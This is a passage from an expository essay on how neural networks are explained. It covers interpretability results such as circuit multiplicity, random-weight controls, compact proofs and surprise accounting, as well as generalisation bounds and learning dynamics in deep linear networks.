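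Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much the circuit an analyst finds depends on the analyst's choice of settings. Mahale searched GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, for the circuit that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The search was repeated with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections. The most common conclusion was that many components in the early layers perform the task, and the second most common was that a few components in the late layers do.

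The circuits did contain information, since among circuits of equal size, two differed in which layers matter most 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for circuits drawn at random. But while the circuits found by Méloux and colleagues all reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, Mahale's behaved alike hardly more often than chance, so many of them may be wrong. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt the software's reliability than to doubt identifiability, and it covers only one model and one task.

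### Does there have to be one true account?

Networks can have several explanations because they contain spare pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. If we remove either unit, the network still gives the correct output for every input. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all have zero error. Preferring smaller circuits would not help us choose between {A} and {B}, because A and B play identical roles.

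We can do better by intervening. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1. Someone who thinks that only B matters would predict 0. The same experiment on B rules out the view that only A matters. Only {A, B} passes both tests. As long as some explanation gets everything right, adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that pass.

This supports one remedy that Méloux and colleagues discuss, a stricter use of causal abstraction. Researchers would have to account for all of a network's internal states and show that any component they leave out makes no causal difference. Martina Vilas and colleagues borrow another remedy from cognitive neuroscience, which is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test at several levels. Both should help, but in a large network, spare pathways may become active only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions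 will expose them. *Position* (2026) asks researchers at least to state their assumptions, for example that a circuit includes every relevant pathway and that swapping activations doesn't switch on a dormant one.

One could also give up the demand for a single explanation and ask only for prediction and control. If either of two groups of units can make a model answer "Simba", we can produce that answer by knowing about just one group, but we need to know about both to prevent it. So usefulness is a reasonable standard only if we say what we want to do. Two explanations that have worked equally well so far may also make different predictions about the next case.

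Méloux and colleagues also point out that physicists accept rival formulations. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but yield the same predictions. Some explanations of networks are equivalent in this way. "At least one input is 1, but not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are 1" mean the same thing, so arguing about which is true of a network would be pointless unless they imply different intermediate steps. The circuits {A} and {B} are not equivalent, because they lead to different predictions about what happens when we set A to 1.

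Ayonrinde and Jaburi could still be right that there is a single ur-explanation. In the example with A and B, there is a fact about how the network works, and we can find it with the right experiments. But a high score on the usual tests isn't enough to show that we have found it.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva avoid part of the problem by asking whether two networks work in the same way, without saying what that way is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

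This method compares two networks by making variants of each, altering components that don't affect how the network does the task. It then measures how similar the networks' activations are, ignoring differences that a linear transformation can remove. The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, and 1 if each is as likely to be closer to the other network as to its own variant.

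They tested this on their six hand-built transformers for checking lists, four that used versions of sorting and two that used counting. There were 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure had high scores. The average was 0.43 between different versions of sorting and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method therefore detected a difference in steps that could not be seen in the outputs, and gave some indication of how large it was.

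On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within another family, Pythia, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. However, to make the variants of these models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the circuit. They took this from the earlier studies, so any mistake in those circuits could affect the comparison.

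### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests will produce about fifty false alarms.

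*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, yet several methods return plausible explanations of them. Saliency maps can look just as sensible after someone randomises the weights. Researchers have also found apparently meaningful features, circuits and causal abstractions in random networks.

The proposed control is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, then

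p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

For example, if 3 of 100 random copies score as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If no copies score as well, 20 are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper applies this control to probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The control measures how much the trained layers add, so the other layers can still contain information about parts of speech. A lot of that information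 is already present in the encoding of the input words and survives a pass through random layers.

In another model, the trained layers did add something. Probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the encoding of their names alone, with an R² of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect). Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, and probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on the random ones.

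Controls other than random networks are useful too. Yavuz also found 12 units that mattered when a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. This comparison shows that the 12 units mattered, but not that they held knowledge about the capital in question. To test that, their activations were replaced with those from questions about other capitals, which changed almost nothing. The units had nearly the same activations for every question, so there is no evidence that they stored anything about a particular city.

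These controls guard against spurious explanations, but they don't single out one explanation, since two incompatible explanations can both do better than every random-network baseline.

### When the translation does the work

Interchange interventions depend on a translation between the network's activations and the variables in an explanation. Researchers usually use only linear translations, such as weighted sums of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm for its task with perfect interchange intervention accuracy if nonlinear translations are also allowed.

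Their main assumption is that every layer has different activations for every input, so the activations identify the input like a serial number. A sufficiently complicated translation can look up the input, work out what the algorithm would do with it, and choose new activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. The translation then contains the algorithm, and we learn nothing about how the network works.

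The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that it solves the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable for real networks. Our exclusive-or network violates the main assumption, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden activations. Therefore, no translation, however complicated, can make its hidden layer fit "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1".

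The theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be found in practice by training translations and evaluating them on new examples. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the translations reached 100 percent accuracy with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. With a small random network and a different task, they reached more than 80 percent. Running the same test on a random network as a control would expose such a result, because the trained network could hardly score better.

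Non-linear translations also erased differences in how well an algorithm fitted each layer. One small network had to decide whether the items in two pairs were equal in both or unequal in both, as opposed to equal in only one. One algorithm for this first checks whether the items in each pair are equal. With linear translations, it fitted the early layers much better than the third, which suggested where the network did the checking. With non-linear translations, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly.

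Researchers who allow any translation can find a mechanism that isn't there. The obvious remedy, allowing only linear translations, may make them miss a real one, because there is strong evidence that networks don't always store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which translations to allow.

The complexity of the translation may still be informative. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer translation was nearly perfect at every stage of training, including before the model had learned anything. Simpler translations became perfect only as training went on, and a linear one came close only in the fully trained model. Researchers who report that an algorithm fits a network could therefore also report the simplest translation that works, and whether an untrained copy of the network needs a more complex one.

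## What makes one accurate account a better explanation than another?

A network's formula and the decision tree derived from it are equally accurate, and even a tiny network can have thousands of interpretations that pass the standard tests. People still find some of these accounts more explanatory than others, and length seems to matter. The clock account of modular addition covers thousands of sums in a few lines, while a complete trace of the computation behind one output can run to a billion steps.

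### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) proposes that understanding something means having a short, accurate representation of it and being able to generate a lot of useful information from that representation. Wilkenfeld knew a student who had memorised an entire proof about a system of logic and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. A logician remembers only the rules of the system and the plan of the proof, and can rebuild the rest.

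Wilkenfeld measures compression by minimum description length. This is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to state a general hypothesis, plus the number needed to state the data given that hypothesis. For data such as 01010101, "zeros and ones alternate, starting with zero" is a short hypothesis that leaves nothing to add. A hypothesis that is too simple leaves a long list of exceptions, which count towards the total.

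One objection is that a zip file is also a compressed description, yet zipping a network's weights doesn't help anyone understand the network. Wilkenfeld replies that the theory is about people, who hardly ever store a proof as a pattern of symbols. This reply rules out zip files but doesn't quite show what is wrong with them. Part of the problem is that we have to unpack a zip file before we can use it, and then we are back to calculating with the weights. The three-case rule for our exclusive-or network is also short, but we can use it as it stands. Shortening a description seems to help when it saves work in answering the questions we want to ask.

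A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that a short program could in principle fully describe AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The program would contain the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed used in training. But to learn anything about AlphaZero's play from it, we would have to repeat the training. The researcher suggests that a better description might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

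The shortest description also mixes patterns with accidents. A random string of a million bits has no description much shorter than itself, although "it is random" covers everything important about it. Theorists therefore distinguish a string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, from its sophistication, which is roughly the length of the part of that program that describes the pattern. In a modular-addition network, the circles are part of the pattern, but whether a unit has frequency 14 or 15 is largely an accident of the starting weights.

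### Proofs that use the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much work it saves to know a mechanism. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Then they proved that each network's accuracy was at least a certain figure. Such a proof has three steps:

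1. Write a procedure that calculates a number from a network's weights.
2. Prove that, for every network of this type, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy.
3. Run the procedure on the network in question. The result is a guaranteed minimum, or bound.

The last step is by far the longest, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations.

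The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. It gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent, but takes about 140 trillion operations.

Shorter proofs use the mechanism. The network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to. The lead of the right answer over a wrong one is therefore a weighted average over the four positions, plus a small contribution from the last number that bypasses the attention step. Compare these three lists:

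- 50, 20, 7, 31
- 50, 20, 20, 31
- 50, 7, 7, 31

If we multiply each lead by the total attention in its list and ignore small effects of position, the first result is exactly halfway between the other two. So if the network gets the second and third lists right, it also gets the first right, and we don't need to check it.

With the numbers 0 to 9, there are 3,439 lists whose largest number is 9. Using the shortcut, we only need lists in which the first three positions contain 9s and copies of at most one other number, and we can ignore the order of the numbers in those positions. If the last number is below 9, there are nine options for it, and the first three positions contain three 9s (1 case), two 9s and one other number (9 cases), or one 9 and two copies of another number (9 cases). This gives 9 × 19 = 171 cases. If the last number is 9, the first three positions contain either three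 9s (1 case) or one, two or three copies of another number, with 9s in any remaining positions (27 cases). This adds 28 cases, for a total of 199. For lists with any largest number, the shortcut reduces the count from 10,000 to 760, and with 64 numbers, from 16.8 million to 178,816.

Gross and colleagues assume the worst-case order. They also store intermediate results, which reduces the proof to about 34 million operations. But the guaranteed accuracy falls to 95.3 percent, because the proof counts a list as wrong whenever any list that stands in for it fails.

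They made even shorter proofs by using more of the mechanism. Attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on which number comes last, so a proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst member. In total they tried 102 strategies, of which these are typical:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
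| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check the stand-in lists | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention pattern | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

(The operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two.)

The last column shows what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality. This is how many numbers we would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the structure the proof assumes is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so we would need 64 scores for each of 16.8 million lists, or about 1.1 billion numbers.

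Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of it seems to come from the huge gaps between brute force, the stand-in lists and everything else. In the last two rows of the table, the longer proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained. The researchers also built the short proofs from what they knew about the mechanism, so it would be surprising if those proofs left more unexplained.

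A comparison between networks is more convincing. Some proofs treat attention as following a single pattern, an approximation that is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. The bound was tighter where the approximation was more accurate, even among proofs of the same length. For one type of proof, the approximation's accuracy explained 41 percent of the variation in the bounds. A proof based on an inaccurate account of the mechanism is still valid, but its bound is looser.

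The method has trouble with small errors that add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention pattern separately, the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. This worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound was useless.

One team later used the method on networks that compose permutations, for which there were two rival accounts. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that the more detailed account gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. The paper also describes an attempt to avoid writing each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers at once as combinations of a few "features". Such a description is easiest to use in a proof if each feature acts independently, so the researchers trained crosscoders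 with a penalty for interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each unit, a crosscoder trained with the penalty retained about 60 percent of its performance, compared with 10 percent for one trained without it. They obtained informative bounds for single layers of a small language model, but not for the whole model.

### That it works and why it works

The brute-force proof proves that a network is accurate, but it doesn't show why. Ordinary mathematics has the same distinction. You can prove that the numbers from 1 to 100 total 5,050 by adding them one by one. If you instead pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, you get fifty pairs that each add up to 101, so you can also see why the total is 5,050 and immediately work out the total for 1 to 1,000.

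Length alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of proof. A proof by induction that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 is about as short as the pairing argument. But it starts from the formula and checks that it still holds after adding the next number, so it doesn't show how anyone could have found the formula. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists object to AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark, arguing that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

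ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes a similar distinction for statistical evidence. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. A statistician would conclude that it almost always outputs 1. On ARC's view, this shows that the pattern has a reason, but not what the reason is. ARC wants to deduce a network's average output from its structure instead. If the inputs are strings of n bits, the default estimate is 0 and nobody has pointed out any relevant structure, the hundred results should raise the estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, because they count only for the inputs tested.

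For some networks, deduction is also faster than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the average, the spread and finer statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. In some cases this method outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100. But the networks had random weights, so they contained no learned mechanism to explain.

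ARC uses "explanation" in an unusual sense. In *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is an input to an algorithm, and it may be as large and unreadable as the network. By Wilkenfeld's definition, a person who had such an explanation wouldn't understand the network.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks, because they have to rule out every harmful interaction between the parts. Proving that no hidden pattern exists is often hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it to be true. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* therefore suggests assuming no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and revising the conclusion if more turns up. For the networks that pick the largest number, this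 approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

Without a proof, we need another way to judge an explanation, and ARC proposes adding up surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. An explanation's surprise counts the details that could have been otherwise but happened to fit.

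ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its upper and lower halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
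| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, we treat each of the circuit's 256 outputs as a coin toss, so finding that they are all TRUE carries 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so once we notice that the final gate is an OR, the surprise falls to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits per output. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely reduces the total surprise by itself, but if we also notice the pattern of ANDs and ORs, we can see that the lower half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the upper half. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR must output TRUE and the outputs carry no remaining surprise.

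The result depends on how much there is to explain. Consider a version with two inputs, "(p and q) or (not p or not q)". The full explanation totals 5 bits when counted in the same way, more than the 4 bits for no explanation. The lowest total is 2.66 bits, for noticing only the final OR. An OR gate with random inputs would output TRUE four times in a row about a third of the time, so perhaps there is little to explain. Yet most people would call "something or its opposite" the best explanation of the small circuit. Surprise accounting measures how well an explanation accounts for something that would otherwise be a coincidence, which may differ from how much it helps someone understand.

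Measuring surprise in bits lets ARC define "full understanding". Training selects one network from many possible ones, and we can measure this selection in bits too. For example, picking one network in a million takes about 20 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that produced the network.

By this standard, very little is understood. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, many of which have to find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten weights, handles lists of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. ARC's explanation of it takes about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, and 26 for comparing the slopes of the output in different regions. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the selection in training. ARC more or less understands a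 network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. In the larger network, researchers found several units that track the largest number so far, but couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy well.

### A list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, judge explanations by a list of "virtues" from the philosophy of science. They first require a mechanistic explanation to describe real parts of the network, trace causes step by step, and make testable predictions. Among explanations that do all this, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

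An explanation is fruitful if it predicts observations that nobody had when they proposed it. The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who distrusts explanations that people can easily adjust to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. If we measure both terms in bits and reverse the sign, we get the complexity of the explanation plus the surprise that remains, which is nearly ARC's total. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi only compare an explanation with its close neighbours, so two very different explanations of the same network can both be hard to vary. The complete trace of an output fails this test, in their view, because a small change to one weight usually makes no difference to performance.

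Another virtue, co-explanation, is the ability to account for several observations together. Suppose a classifier labels two photographs from the same place "wolf", and the explanation is that it reacts to snow. If there is a 50 percent chance that the place was snowy, each label has a probability of 0.5. The probability of both labels together is also 0.5, because either both photographs show snow or neither does. If the labels were independent, their joint probability would be 0.25. The co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

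Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the list to rate four methods:

- Clustering sorts inputs into groups and uses a typical member to represent each group. It makes testable predictions but doesn't describe a mechanism.
- Sparse autoencoders describe the activations in one layer as combinations of a few features from a long list. They cover only part of the mechanism, and researchers can often improve the fit by adding features without a good reason.
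- Circuits describe mechanisms and make testable predictions, but researchers usually study them one at a time, with no general laws about which circuits to expect.
- Compact proofs do best, because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly and usually need a real mechanism to give a useful bound.

Compact proofs are also the only method that scores even middling on using general laws. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because a compact proof tests an existing explanation, while the other methods also produce explanations. Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs.

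The virtues can conflict. Gross and colleagues found that simpler proofs gave weaker guarantees. Two measures of simplicity can also rank the same descriptions differently. Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with five features from a list of 1,024, and another uses four features from a list of about a million. The second description is simpler if we count features. But picking a feature takes 10 bits from the short list and 20 from the long one, so the first description takes 50 bits and the second 80. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring autoencoders' descriptions in bits discourages splitting one feature into many narrower ones.

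### Truth or taste?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that the virtues they list make an explanation more likely to be true. This is easy to accept for accuracy and fruitfulness, since a false account could keep predicting new observations correctly only by luck. It is harder to see why a simple account should be more likely to be true than a complicated one that fits equally well.

The best argument for preferring simplicity is about overfitting. Wilkenfeld gives the example of 22 measurements that roughly follow a simple curve. A more complicated curve can pass closer to every point, but partly by fitting random errors, so it predicts the next measurement less well. This argument applies when our data are noisy and we want to predict new cases. Wilkenfeld accepts that someone who cared only about those 22 points would understand them better with the complicated curve.

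Researchers can read a trained network's weights without measurement error, and training may have produced something messy, so a simple account can mislead. From its analysis of the ten-weight network, ARC built a tidier version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1, and this version never makes a mistake. A description of the tidy network is simpler than a description of the trained one and matches the trained network's output more than 99.99 percent of the time, but it can't explain why the trained network sometimes fails. For the task of the 432-weight network, ARC built a version by hand that is 99 percent accurate, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained network. Most of the trained network's units have no known counterpart in the hand-built one, so the simple account may not even describe how the trained network gets its right answers.

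Scores that add complexity to remaining surprise limit this problem, because each output that a simple account gets wrong worsens its score. Somebody still has to decide which facts about the network the account should cover. The tidy version is the better explanation if we only want to know how a network of this kind could find the second-largest number, but an engineer who wants to know why the trained network gets almost one list in twenty wrong needs the messy details.

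## Do theorems about simplified networks explain real ones?

Theorists study many networks that nobody uses, such as ARC's hand-built network and networks with infinitely many units, because they can prove things about them. As Räz points out, the theorems themselves contain no falsehoods. The idealisation comes in when someone applies a theorem to a network that doesn't meet its assumptions.

### What a network could compute

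Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error ε above zero. According to the universal approximation theorem, there is a network with one hidden layer of N units such that, for every x in the region,

|f(x) − Σ a_i σ(w_i · x + b_i)| < ε

Here σ is the operation that each unit applies, such as ReLU, and the sum runs over the N units.

When a network has one input, each ReLU unit adds a bend, so the network can represent any connected line made of straight pieces. If we approximate x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight pieces of equal width whose ends lie on the curve, the largest error is 0.0025. With a hundred pieces, it is 0.000025. But a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and dividing each input's range into ten would give 10³⁰⁷² cells, far too many for this method to work.

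The theorem explains why networks with hidden units aren't restricted to a narrow range of functions, unlike networks without them, which can't even compute exclusive-or. It doesn't explain why networks succeed where other methods fail, because polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on such a region. As Räz argued, it is only a how-possibly explanation, since training may not find a suitable network. It also doesn't explain performance on new data, since a network that can represent the right function can also represent countless wrong ones that match it on every training example.

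### Guarantees about new data

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. Such a bound is hard to prove because training picks the classifier for how well it fits the examples. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than the others to do well on the next ten.

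A bound therefore has to allow for the number of candidates. If there are M possible classifiers and n training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the new data, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This holds for all M classifiers at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks. Theorists call this approach uniform convergence.

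Suppose a network has 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits. There are then 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible networks, so ln M is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 19, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most about 1,900 percent. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines a bound as vacuous if it exceeds the largest possible loss, which here is 100 percent. There are subtler ways to measure the flexibility of a class of networks, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns that bounds based on counting parameters are often vacuous for modern networks.

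In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network of exactly this size on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then gave every training image a random label and trained the network again.

| Training labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | On | 100% | 89.05% |
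| True | Off | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | Off | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised the random labels perfectly and then did no better than chance on new images. The architecture, the number of weights and the training method were the same for true and random labels, so none of them can explain by itself why the network generalised only when trained on the true labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that training only ever reaches a small and simple part of the class. If the reachable part were simple, training error and test error would be close for any labels. Test error has to be high with random labels, so training error should have been high too, but it was zero.

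The experiment also involved training the network without regularisers, which are measures that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay or training on randomly cropped images. Statisticians had often credited regularisers with making large models generalise. Without them, the network's test accuracy fell by only about three percentage points, so they help but are not the main reason it generalises.

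Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights rather than their number. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, using one example per training step. The test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the error by almost two thirds and make the bounds nearly five times as large. The problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

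Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that no refinement of this approach will help in certain artificial cases, such as a linear classifier with far more weights than training examples. Even if we consider only classifiers that gradient descent could pick and that have a true error of at most ε, the best possible uniform convergence bound is still at least 1 − ε, which is nearly vacuous. For each training set, there is another, equally typical set of examples that the trained classifier gets entirely wrong, even though it is right about almost all new data. A bound that covers every classifier on a typical sample has to allow for such mismatches. The proof doesn't rule out useful bounds for networks trained with weight decay, nor does it show that practical networks resemble the artificial cases.

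All of this is consistent with the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a guarantee that holds for any source of data requires a class of limited flexibility. A network can do well on the data we have without that guarantee.

### How special is deep learning?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much of this puzzle is not specific to neural networks. One example is a 150th-degree polynomial fitted with a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. The polynomial uses mostly low powers and predicts well when the data lie near a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly by using the high powers. Simple linear models also show "double descent", in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows.

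Wilson adds that a decades-old type of bound covers these cases. It replaces ln M with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight we give classifier h before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most 1. For example, we can give a classifier a weight of 2^−C if its description takes C bits in some code. The bound then doesn't depend on the number of possible classifiers. If a network gets all 50,000 training images right and we can compress it to 10,000 bits, its true error is at most 26 percent (again with δ = 0.05). Wilson cites a related bound of 16.6 percent for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10.

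Random labels no longer cause a problem. Recording a randomly chosen label from ten classes for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces the labels can't, on average, have a shorter description than that. The bound is then 107 percent, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

It is less clear that this explains why networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to accounts that credit generalisation to the simplicity of the trained network. Any classifier has a short description in some code, and they know of no theorem that links an individual classifier's simplicity to good generalisation. The bound with P(h) is not such a theorem, because it holds for every code we fix in advance, including one that gives the shortest descriptions to the most bizarre classifiers. The bound works because only a few classifiers can have short descriptions,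 so it is very unlikely that one of them would fit the data by luck.

So the bound explains why we should expect a network that fits the data and is compressible to work on new data. We would still have to explain why training on real photographs produces networks that are compressible in a code chosen beforehand. Wilson cites evidence that large networks tend towards compressible solutions, but calls it an open question why this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

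A tighter bound isn't necessarily a better explanation either. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtain some of the tightest bounds so far by looking at the activations in a network's last hidden layer. They classify each new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar activations. Their bound adds up three error rates, with allowances for chance:

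- how often the vote is wrong
- how often the vote and the network disagree
- how often the network disagrees with a copy trained on four fifths of the data

For one network on CIFAR-10, the bound is 12.4 percent and the actual test error is 4.3 percent. An ordinary test gives a tighter guarantee, though it gives no information about why the network works. If we test a single finished network on 10,000 new images, M is 1 and the first formula gives 4.3 + 1.2 = 5.5 percent.

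Göring and colleagues' bound is more informative than that because it has separate parts. The vote steadily improved as they trained wider networks, and the temporary rise in error during double descent came from disagreement between the vote and the network. So the hidden layers had already separated the classes well, but the last step used that separation poorly.

### Linear networks that learn in stages

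Other theorists simplify the network until they can calculate the whole course of its training. One example is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no ReLU or similar operation. With two layers, its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, so it can't compute anything that a single table couldn't. But *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that the second layer changes how the network learns.

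Suppose a network has to learn facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Four properties, such as being able to move, have the value 1 for the animals and −1 for the plants. Two more properties have the value 1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants. Singular value decomposition splits these facts into independent patterns and gives each a strength. The pattern "animal or plant" has a strength of 4, and "canary or salmon" has a strength of 2.

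If the weights start out small and aligned with the patterns, the network learns each pattern separately. Let a and b be the weights for one pattern in the first and second layers, and s its strength. The network has learned the pattern when ab = s, so the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab changes at the rate

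du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small, this is about 2su, so the pattern grows exponentially, and stronger patterns grow faster. If u starts at 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time ln(s/0.001 − 1)/(2s). This time is 1.04 for "animal or plant" and 1.90 for "canary or salmon". At time 1.4, the network has learned 95 percent of the first pattern and only 12 percent of the second. The loss would therefore show plateaus with sudden drops between them.

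We can check why the network learns in stages by removing a layer. A one-layer network follows du/dt = s − u, so if it starts from zero, it learns half of each pattern by time 0.69, however strong the pattern is. So the two-layer network learns in stages because it multiplies two small weights together, and each can grow only slowly while the other is small.

The calculation assumes the convenient starting weights and inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. Real training meets neither condition. Still, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites studies in which ordinary networks also learn simpler functions first, and reports that smaller starting weights strengthen the tendency to learn one component before another. The formula predicts this strengthening, because the gap between the two learning times widens as the starting value of u shrinks. According to *Neural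 networks* (2023), choices that work well for training deep linear networks also work well for nonlinear ones. These findings are fairly good evidence that the explanation also applies to ordinary networks, although they could have additional reasons for learning in stages.

Räz is more cautious about the related result that training certain linear networks with one hidden layer never gets stuck in a poor solution. The result shows how training could avoid getting stuck, but ordinary networks may do so for a different reason.

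### Infinitely wide networks

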